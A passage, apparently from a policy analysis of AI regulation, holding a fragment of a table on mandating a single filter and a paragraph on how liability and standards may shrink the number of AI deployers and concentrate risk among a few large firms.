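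| Compulsory adoption of one filter | Opting out and selection | Common failure, displacement beyond the law's reach and cuts to other precautions |

Unlike a subsidy, liability and standards make it more expensive to offer an AI system, so they tend to reduce the number of deployers. That lowers risk if the companies that leave were the careless ones. But if small companies leave because they can't afford lawyers and audits, their users may move to a few large deployers, and a fault at any one of those would then affect more people.
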